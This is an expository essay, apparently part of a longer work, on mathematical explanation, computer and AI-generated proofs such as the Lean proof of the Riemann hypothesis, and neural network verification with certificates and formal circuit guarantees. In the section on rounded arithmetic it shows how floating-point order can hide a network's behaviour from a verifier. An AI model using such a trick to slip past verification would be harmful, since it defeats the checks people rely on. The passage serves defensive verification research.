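People can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard's reaction to the proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The reason may be somewhere in the code, still unfound. But a proof can also establish a theorem without containing anything that people would call a reason, as even some very short proofs do.

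### Two proofs about odd numbers

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 = 3².

One proof uses induction. The claim holds for n = 1, since 1 = 1². Suppose it holds for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the claim holds for n + 1 as well, and therefore for every n.

The other proof starts with a single dot. Three more dots, placed in an L around it, make a 2 × 2 square, and five more make a 3 × 3 square. The L that enlarges an n × n square has n dots along one side, n along the other and one in the corner, or 2n + 1 in total. Consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 add up to a square because each one after the first is the number of dots needed to enlarge one square to the next.

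Many readers feel that only the second proof shows why the theorem is true. The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally don't explain, because one could just as well start at n = 5 and work both up and down. If the usual proof explained the theorem, the case n = 1 would help explain the case n = 5. If the alternative proof explained it, the case n = 5 would help explain the case n = 1. Explanations can't be circular, and Lange saw no reason to prefer one starting point. Alan Baker replied that starting at 1 is simpler and less contrived.

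The two proofs in this example are more similar than they look, because the step n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)² describes adding the L-shaped border in algebra. A reader who notices this may find the induction explanatory too.

### Accounts of mathematical explanation

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characterizing property, which sets the objects in the theorem apart from others of the same family. A reader should be able to substitute a different object and see how the result changes. The dot proof meets this condition. If the dots form growing cubes instead of squares, the layer added to a cube of side n has (n + 1)³ − n³ dots, so 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on add up to cubes.

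Part of the four-colour proof also passes. Discharging relies on a total charge of 12, which comes from Euler's formula for the plane. For a triangulation of a doughnut, V − E + F is 0 and so is the total charge, so some vertex has degree 6 or less. Seven colours always leave one free for that vertex, so seven are enough, and some maps on a doughnut need all seven. In the plane, the same argument gives a vertex of degree 5 or less and shows that six colours are enough, which is two more than necessary. Kempe's swaps reduce the number to five. Reducing it to four takes hundreds of configurations, and nothing in the reducibility test shows a reader why a particular configuration is reducible.

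Philip Kitcher held that explanation is unification. On his view, the best system for organizing what we know derives the most results from the fewest patterns of argument, and an argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to that system. The patterns must be strict, or a single loose one could cover everything. The four-colour proof does well by this standard. The 1997 version applies the same kind of test to all 633 configurations, and graph theorists use discharging to prove many other theorems. Yet Halmos said that mathematicians learn nothing from the proof. His reaction is evidence against Kitcher's account, at least as an account of understanding, because applying the same test every time can still give surprising results.

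On Lange's own account, from 2014, a proof explains a theorem if it derives the feature that strikes people from a similar feature of the setup. In one of his examples, the three digits in any row, column or diagonal of a calculator keypad are written forwards and then backwards, as in 123321. All sixteen numbers formed this way are divisible by 37. Dividing them one at a time proves this, but it still looks like a coincidence. A second proof uses the fact that the three digits are always equally spaced, so they can be written as a, a + d and a + 2d. The number is then 1221 × (91a + 10d), which is divisible by 37 because 1221 = 33 × 37. This proof explains the result because it derives the striking feature, that all sixteen numbers are divisible by 37, from a form they all share.

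People find the four-colour theorem striking because so few colours are enough for every map, however complicated. In the proof, this result depends on hundreds of separate checks that all succeed. Lange's account therefore fits Ian Stewart's complaint about a "monstrous coincidence" better than the other two do.

### Whether a long list of cases can explain

Some proofs by cases seem to explain their theorems. For example, there are at most five regular solids because at least three faces meet at each corner and their angles must add up to less than 360°. Triangles have 60° angles, so three, four or five can meet at a corner. Only three squares or three pentagons can. Three hexagons make 360° and lie flat. Few people would ask for a deeper reason than this list of cases.

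The length of the list may not determine whether the proof explains its theorem. If the same rule about angles had allowed 600 regular solids instead of five, a reader would still see why each one was on the list. In the four-colour proof, the reader knows what the test is but has to wait for the computer to give the result.

A defender can go further and say that some theorems have no deeper reason. If four colours are enough only because every configuration happens to work out, the complete list is the explanation and no further one exists. This may be true, but an unreadable proof can't establish it, because someone may still find a better proof.

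The opposite view is that nothing explains a theorem until someone understands it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. By this definition, oddly, Alpöge's files would not be a proof now but could become one next year, unchanged, once somebody worked out what they contain. It seems more natural to say that the dots would show why odd numbers add up to squares even if nobody had looked at them yet. An explanation needs to be something people *could* grasp, and whether they could grasp 17 million lines of code is still an open question.

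### Thurston on understanding

William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and arose because people wanted to understand it as well as know it was true. This fits Halmos, but Deligne worried about mistakes.

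Thurston also had an example from his own career. In the 1970s he proved, without a computer, a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Other mathematicians then left the subject, and some advised students not to enter it. Thurston partly blamed his papers, in which he proved the results but didn't convey how he thought about them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put more effort into sharing the background, and that field grew.

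Terence Tao has a similar worry about AI proofs, which he illustrated with the Navier–Stokes problem in a post of 3 September 2026 (Tao, 2026). Engineers and forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid calculations work, so a solution would hardly change those calculations. Most of the value lies in the methods that people would develop while solving the problem. An AI could solve it without conveying any methods, leaving people with less reason to develop them.

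Drawing on Thurston, Klowden and Tao (2026) say in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that a good argument has a causal narrative showing which parts are crucial and which are routine. A reader who knows what each part is for also has a better chance of repairing a mistake.

James Weatherall and Jesse Wolfson take a stronger position in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They call a proof epistemically valuable if it can do the jobs that proofs do for mathematicians, and argue that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Kempe's false proof illustrates why it isn't necessary, since every later proof of the four-colour theorem relies on his swaps. To show that it isn't sufficient, critics often use Yehuda Rav's thought experiment, in which an oracle announces whether any given statement is true.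 Rav thought this would end mathematics, because people invent concepts and methods while looking for proofs.

Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that merely generating correct proofs does not contribute to mathematics. This follows only if the value of a proof does not include the value of knowing that its theorem is true. But users of Miller's prime test needed to know only that the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Rav's oracle also differs from Alpöge's proof, which comes with an argument that people can search for ideas.

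### The 200-terabyte proof

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a problem for which Ronald Graham had offered $100. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Graham asked whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They showed that this can be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825, so the answer is no.

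The first half is easy to check because the three published a colouring, and a short program can test it on every triple. The second half requires ruling out more than 10²³⁵⁵ colourings. For each triple, Heule and colleagues wrote one condition that its numbers are not all red and another that they are not all blue. They divided the search into about a million parts and used 800 processors to show, in about two days, that no part had a solution. The proof took up 200 terabytes. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later confirmed the result with a checker that they had proved correct in Coq.

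It is possible to say a little about why 7,825 causes trouble. It is the longest side in seven triples, including

625² + 7800² = 7825² and 5180² + 5865² = 7825².

If 625 and 7,800 are both red while 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, neither colour is available for 7,825. The proof shows that every good colouring of the smaller numbers leads to a clash of this kind. But 325 is also the longest side in seven triples, and the numbers up to 325 can be coloured without a clash. The combined effect of thousands of triples distinguishes 7,825, and the record shows this only by eliminating one possibility after another.

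Later work has not explained that number. In 2017 Heule produced a proof ten times as large for a similar problem about sums. In 2023 Nikos Frantzikinakis, Oleksiy Klurman and Joel Moreira gave an ordinary, readable proof that, with any finite number of colours, the two shorter sides of some triple have the same colour. The third number can have a different colour, so their theorem doesn't replace the computer proof. Heule and Kullmann have suggested that some simple true statements, which they called "alien truths", may have only gigantic proofs.

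### Whether unreadable proofs become readable

Some very difficult proofs have become much easier. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored the argument, which had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof. In the early 1940s André Weil used sophisticated geometry to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof for a large class of these curves in 1969, and Alpöge's argument descends from Stepanov's.

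Computer proofs have a worse record of being followed by readable ones. Fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, the four-colour theorem still has no readable proof, and the newest one uses more than five times as many configurations as theirs. The Pythagorean triples proof is only ten years old, so there has been less time to find a readable alternative. Ruffini and Weil also wrote for human readers, however few, and Abel and Stepanov contributed new ideas rather than just simplifying the existing proofs.

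### Digesting the Riemann proof

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it with two other new results from most to least "digested". The first was a proof that the motion of a fluid without friction can become infinite in a finite time, which Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written for people to read. The second was a proof of the same thing for fluids with friction. It had a clear strategy, which was to construct an approximate solution numerically and then show that an exact one is nearby, but the paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof was last because it existed only in Lean.

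All three had Lean code, and Alpöge had worked on each with extensive help from AI. They differed in how much work people had done to make them readable. Tao (2026) notes that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking arguments that came partly from AI for an earlier result on fluids, and that Buckmaster could explain some of the key ideas over the phone.

Nobody could do that for the whole Riemann proof in November. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called the figure of 250,000 pages for the written version a joke. The written version has about 60,000 pages, which is not much easier to read. Torres reports an early prediction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

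The outline was available much sooner. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first concerns the difference between a weighted count of the primes up to x and its expected value. If the hypothesis is true, this difference stays within about 0.05√x of a constant. Alpöge's proof gives a weaker upper bound, only slightly above √x, for certain combinations of such differences. The bound holds throughout long ranges of x, such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are always more such ranges beyond any given point.

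The second stage shows that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the difference swing up and down by an amount that grows roughly like x^0.6, which would eventually exceed the ceiling. The third stage uses a symmetry. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second stage rules out. All the paired zeros must therefore have real part exactly 1/2.

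A number theorist can easily follow the last two stages, but they mostly replace the question of why the hypothesis is true with the question of why the ceiling holds. The proof derives the ceiling from chains of about √x theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and from a large amount of modern number theory.

Other accounts stop at much the same place. Rubinstein wrote a guide with help from several AI systems, posting a 164-page version the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation from an estimate about primes and also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. These gaps are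 in the explanations, not the Lean proof, but they show where people stop understanding the argument.

Meanwhile the code has become much shorter. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original. The rest builds tools, many of them well-established theories that Lean's library lacked. Deleting unused code would have saved at most about 8 per cent. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, written by Claude, and another of about 300,000 lines with notes for human readers. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries and then restructured it. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

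Jay estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the original ratio of code to text and an original text of 250,000 pages. If the original text is 60,000 pages, the estimate falls to about 310. Neither number is reliable, because compressed code may need more explanation per line. No mathematician had read the new version from beginning to end when Sernau released it.

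### Hidden explanations and missing ones

The Riemann proof may contain an explanation that nobody has extracted, while the Pythagorean triples proof seems to contain none. It is hard to be sure, because a proof can be enormous even when its theorem has an obvious explanation. For example, if eleven pigeons occupy ten holes, some hole has at least two pigeons. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that proofs of this principle grow exponentially with the number of pigeons in resolution, a simple system of logic closely related to the methods of programs like Heule's. Resolution therefore cannot express the obvious explanation concisely.

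Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an incomprehensible AI proof may have an equivalent form that people can understand. One could look for it by rewriting the proof using familiar concepts and naming recurring patterns. Sernau's success suggests that the Riemann code had many such patterns. But saving space isn't enough to make a proof understandable. Heule and colleagues reduced their 200-terabyte proof to a 68-gigabyte file from which a computer can regenerate it, and nobody understood the theorem better afterwards.

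Steiner's idea of changing the object gives a more useful test. Someone who replaced a² + b² = c² with another equation would have to run a new search, and the old record would be little help in predicting the answer. Alpöge's method already covers a family of functions besides zeta, and he expects it to extend further. This suggests the argument relies on something general, which a person might be able to identify and state.

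The clearest evidence that the code contains an explanation would come from a mathematician who took an idea from it, said why that idea keeps the sum over primes below the ceiling, and used it to settle a case the code doesn't cover. A short proof by an entirely different route would be just as welcome to anyone who wants to understand the primes. McBurnett quotes Tao's hope that each result will be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". But if the right proof had nothing in common with the first, it would show that the Riemann hypothesis has an explanation without showing that Alpöge's 17 million lines contained it.

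## Certificates computed by neural network verifiers

People can prove things about a neural network without understanding it. A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition. If the condition fails, the verifier may find a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output does not meet it.

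For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of full brightness in each pixel, and the condition might be that the network still labels every such picture "cat". A common test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 internal units. Someone has to write the condition as inequalities, which is possible for a turn advisory but not yet for something as broad as honesty.

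### Bounds and cases

Most of these networks use ReLU units, which return max(0, x), the same operation as pos in the toy network near the beginning. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.

The simplest method, bound propagation, produces a list of ranges like the toy network's certificate. Each of the two units lies between 0 and 1, so f(x) is at most 2. This bound is true but too loose, again because it allows both units to equal 1 at once.

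Splitting at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is 0 or more, the second unit gives 0 and f(x) = x, which is at most 1. If x is 0 or less, the first unit gives 0 and f(x) = −x, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1.

The best verifiers use straight lines as bounds before they split the problem into cases. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and bounds ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) by exactly 1, without splitting. Lines don't always give the exact maximum. The largest value of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) on the same range is ½, but the best bound from lines is ¾, so a verifier that needs the exact answer still has to split.

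A verifier doesn't need to split a unit if the bounds already show that the unit's input never changes sign. Each remaining unit can be on or off, so n undecided units can lead to 2ⁿ cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers seldom check every case, because one split often decides other units too, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network.

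This is proof by cases, as in the four-colour theorem, and it is valid because the cases cover every possibility and the claim holds in each. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created test problems for verifiers by turning random logical formulas into ReLU networks. Each network has an input that produces a certain output exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. In principle, one could encode the Pythagorean triples problem in the same way. Appel and Haken's cases covered every map, but a verifier's cases are patterns of on and off units in a single network, so the verifier may have to start again if someone retrains the network.

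### Certificates and their checkers

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to trust, because verifiers are complicated programs that can have bugs and usually round numbers in their calculations. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how the verifier Marabou can support such a report with a certificate that a separate, simpler program checks.

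The certificate is a tree of splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction, as in Flyspeck's linear programs. Suppose the claim is that f(x) never reaches 1.5, and the tree has two branches. In the first, f(x) = x, x ≤ 1 and f(x) ≥ 1.5, and adding these with multipliers of 1 gives 1.5 ≤ 1. The second reaches the same contradiction with −x in place of x. The checker confirms that the two branches cover every x and then does the arithmetic.

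Checking each branch is easy, but there may be many branches. If a method always gave short certificates, NP would equal coNP, which means roughly that whenever a "yes" answer has short evidence, a "no" answer does too. Most computer scientists think this is false.

Certificates are large even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) measured them by counting the lists of multipliers. Marabou also records intermediate facts that it derives, each with its own list. Many of these facts are unnecessary, and removing them made the certificates much smaller.

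| Networks | Average lists, before and after | Average checking time, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 8 s |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |

Before this change, checking a certificate for the digit network took longer than the verification itself, which averaged 1,278 seconds. Marabou also ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. The simplest form of pruning eliminated these memory failures, but Marabou then ran out of time on 29 problems. The largest network tested was the digit classifier, with 1,750 ReLU units and about 575,000 parameters. Isac and colleagues had included every set of problems from the field's annual competition that the certificate-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle.

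On one ACAS Xu problem, Marabou either ran out of memory or produced a certificate that failed the check, depending on the version. Isac and colleagues suspect that rounding errors had built up. A user would have had no warning of this without a certificate.

The checker can also make errors. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and also rounds its numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic, and proved in the proof assistant Imandra that whenever it accepts a certificate, no counterexample exists. The Lean checker con-leche also has a proof of its own. The new Imandra checker took between 4.5 and 5 times as long as the original verification and checking. *Proof-Carrying Verification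 for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also proposes exact checking, with every multiplier written as a fraction.

Lean can also check certificates that other programs produce, and *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for networks defined inside Lean. Size is an obstacle here too, and Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down can crash a proof assistant, since even networks considered small have tens of millions of parameters.

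### The largest networks

Verifiers can handle much larger networks if they don't have to produce certificates. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line bounds with splitting on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

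The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 240 times as many as the digit network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, though some let only a single pixel change while others let all 150,528 input values change. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition also included two small vision transformers, which use the same basic design as today's language models. They had at most 76,000 parameters, and the proposers had removed layers to make them easier to verify, but α,β-CROWN still left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved.

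The competition uses "proved" in a weak sense. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claim of proof unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. It received credit for 204 of these answers, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

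Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. It may be better at transformers than α,β-CROWN, or it may have a bug, and certificates would allow someone to tell which. The proposers had removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose an unsound verifier. The organizers have made certificates a longer-term goal. In the meantime, one set of problems contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find. α,β-CROWN lost points on only one answer, which was in that set.

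Certificates will matter more as AI systems write the verifiers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work on Vibecheck, which came second, over two months under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. That is an excellent record, but trusting Vibecheck because of its record is like Tymoczko's Martians trusting Simon because of his. If Vibecheck produced certificates, people could check its results without relying on its record or reading its code.

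### Circuits with provable guarantees

A certificate can show that a network's output stays within a limit without explaining how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain networks in terms of their parts. They often look for a circuit, a small subset of the parts that seems to produce some behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually fix all the other parts at constant values, called patching, and check on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to replace these sample checks with proofs, and define three kinds of guarantee.

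- *Input robustness* means that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region.
- *Patching robustness* means that the output also stays within the tolerance when the other parts take any values they could have for inputs in a region, and not just one fixed set of values.
- *Minimality* means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts.

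The first two can be written as ordinary verification problems. Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and a copy of the full network into one larger network, then use the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than the tolerance. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time, leaving a part out only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee.

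Hadad and colleagues distinguish four strengths of minimality, because a circuit that breaks when any single part is removed may still work when several are removed together. In one of their examples, a network has six parts that each compute 0 or 1 from two inputs, A and B, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts give 1. The whole network always returns B. Its first part copies B, and its second and third both copy A. These three parts alone also return B, because the two copies of A cancel. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of A leaves a working circuit with one part. The strongest form of minimality requires that no working circuit have fewer parts.

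They tested the method on four kinds of image: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). For the digits, a part was a single unit. For the other images, it was a filter, which is a group of units that detects one pattern across the image. The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found using α,β-CROWN. The fourth column gives the share of sampled circuits that kept the guarantee across the whole region.

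| Images | Average parts, sampling | Average parts, verifier | Sampled circuits that held | Average time, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

All the circuits found with the verifier necessarily held, because the method never removes a part without a proof. The low figures for sampling are more informative, because they show that most of the circuits found by sampling matched the network on the sampled inputs but not on nearby inputs. Adding between one and three parts on average was enough to fix this. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, so the proofs took thousands of times as much computing time.

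The patching results were similar. When the researchers chose circuits by setting the other parts to zero or to their average values, 33 to 63 per cent held for the full range of values. The verified circuits all held, were about the same size, and took 3 to 90 minutes each to find. In a third experiment, Hadad and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. Some of their circuits were exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit works.

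These guarantees cover a circuit's output but don't provide a mechanistic explanation. A circuit identifies which parts are enough but not what they compute, whereas compact proofs start from an account of what the parts compute. Several circuits may also satisfy the same guarantee. In the example with six parts, the second and fourth together also return B, and neither can be removed. This circuit and the one-part circuit suggest different accounts of how the network gets its answer. The guarantees also depend on α,β-CROWN being correct, since it doesn't produce certificates for a separate program to check.

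### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers' proofs, like the toy network's certificate, assume exact arithmetic, while real networks typically round to about seven significant digits or fewer. This gap exists even when every chip works as designed, so it is separate from Fetzer's objection that a proof about a program can't rule out a faulty chip.

Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so

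(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Someone could use rounding to hide behaviour from a verifier. Suppose the earlier example is changed to f(x) + 5 × ReLU(1 − c), where c is the sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. With exact arithmetic, c is 1, the new term is 0, and the output never exceeds 1, so a certificate of that bound would be valid. But a computer that adds the three numbers from left to right gets c = 0, and the output can be as high as 6.

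George and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration by Jia and Rinard that numerical error can make a verifier's claim of robustness false. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that an attacker can design a network whose behaviour depends on where it runs, and that verifying only the exact version would not reveal this. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the deployed network may not be a single fixed function.

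Exact certificates protect against rounding errors in the verifier, which could lead it to report a proof that doesn't exist, but they don't protect against rounding in the deployed network. Verifying in full precision has the same limitation unless the deployed network also runs in full precision.

The competition's earlier rules allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a small amount, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both be right. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A verifier kept its points if its input was in the region and the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001. Such a near miss didn't count against another verifier's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another system.

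One remedy is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this for networks written in C, and provides 912 test problems with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The largest of these networks is less than a third of the size of the digit network for which Marabou produced certificates, and far smaller than VGG-16. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) instead adapts a method based on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

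TorchLean can interpret the same network definition with exact numbers or with 32-bit rounding, so a user can make explicit which version a theorem is about. George and colleagues acknowledge that the fast code that runs on graphics processors remains outside the proof. They also point out that a network can change when someone converts it from one file format to another, or when two programs treat the edges of an image differently. The certificate may then apply to a different network from the one in use.

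## Compact proofs and heuristic estimates as tests of network explanations

A standard verifier can certify a network's behaviour without anyone explaining what its parts compute. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead try to turn a mechanistic explanation into a proof that the network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs. A good explanation should save them from checking most inputs one by one.

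A bound on a network's accuracy can always be proved without understanding how the network works. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but may take impossibly long. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0 per cent takes no work but is useless. In between, running the network on half the inputs proves that it is at least 50 per cent accurate if it gets them all right. Gross and colleagues ask whether an explanation leads to a better bound than this kind of partial check for the same amount of work. They judge the explanation by the length of the proof and by how close the proved bound is to the true accuracy.

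Each proof combines a program with a general argument. The program calculates a bound from the network's weights. The argument, which Gross and colleagues wrote by hand, proves that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound useless but not false. Since the argument is short compared with a record of the program's run, they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They don't count the time they spent studying the network.

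Gross told Filan (2025), in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, that he originally wanted proofs about networks for their own sake. Such proofs turned out to be so hard to get that he now values them mainly as a way to measure explanations.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 8,320 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average these were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

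The network gives each of the four numbers an attention weight and uses these weights to average the numbers' contributions to 64 scores, one for each possible answer. The last number also makes a small direct contribution to the scores. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

Gross and colleagues studied one copy and found a simple mechanism, which they then confirmed in the others. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network raises the scores of the numbers it attends to. If the input is 12, 40, 7, 39, then 40 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 39 gets nearly all the rest, so 40 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The score-raising is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

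This account greatly reduces the number of cases to check. Take the input 30, 50, 10, 20. The network is right if 50 scores higher than every other answer, such as 49. Because attention takes an average, one can work out how much each number in the input raises or lowers 49's score relative to 50's and add up the results. Suppose 50 contributes −8, 20 contributes −1, 30 contributes +3 and 10 contributes +1. The total is −5, so 49 scores lower than 50. Replacing the 10 with a second 30 would raise the total to −3. Whichever of 10 and 30 favors 49 more, replacing the other with a copy of it can never lower the total. So if the network is right on both 30, 50, 30, 20 and 10, 50, 10, 20, it must also be right on 30, 50, 10, 20.

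Gross and colleagues therefore need to check only inputs that contain at most one value besides the largest and the last. They also assume the worst possible order, which weakens the result only slightly because order has little effect. This leaves 178,816 cases, or about one for every 94 inputs. They calculate each number's effects once and reuse them, so each case is quick to check. The proof takes about 4 million times less arithmetic than running the network on every input.

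The average bound falls from 99.92 to 95.3 per cent, although the networks are as accurate as before. It falls because Gross and colleagues have to count an input as a failure if the network gets any of its simpler inputs wrong, even if the network gets the original right.

Gross and colleagues reduce the arithmetic further by using the fact that smaller numbers get less attention. A number five below the largest gets less than 1/480 as much attention, so it can contribute little to an error. They group together all the numbers that are far enough below the largest and assume that each contributes as much to an error as the worst of them. They then no longer need a separate case for each possible third number, and the arithmetic falls by another factor of 16, but the bound drops to 70.2 per cent. They can also replace a 64 × 64 table of attention scores with a single list that gives one score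 for each number, regardless of the last number.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| At most one other value | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Small numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Attention table replaced by a list | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the error | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

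The last column counts the numbers that someone would still have to fill in by observation if the explanation were right. Treating the network as a black box leaves 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, about 1.1 billion scores in total. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variations on the methods in the last three rows.

The bounds in the table get worse as the proofs use more of the explanation, because every simplification discards some detail. This seems to count against the idea that understanding leads to good proofs, but it is fairer to compare networks that received the same type of proof. Among the 151 networks, those that fit the single-list description of attention better had tighter bounds. For the type of proof where this was clearest, the fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

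The savings are much larger for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on such tasks, with inputs of up to 20 numbers. Running every input of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The second proof in the table takes less than two minutes for inputs of this length and establishes an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent for 10 numbers and 94.1 per cent for 5.

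### Structureless noise

Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1 in magnitude. If all the signs agree, the magnitude is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that some of the errors cancel, and the simplest way to show that is to check all 10,000.

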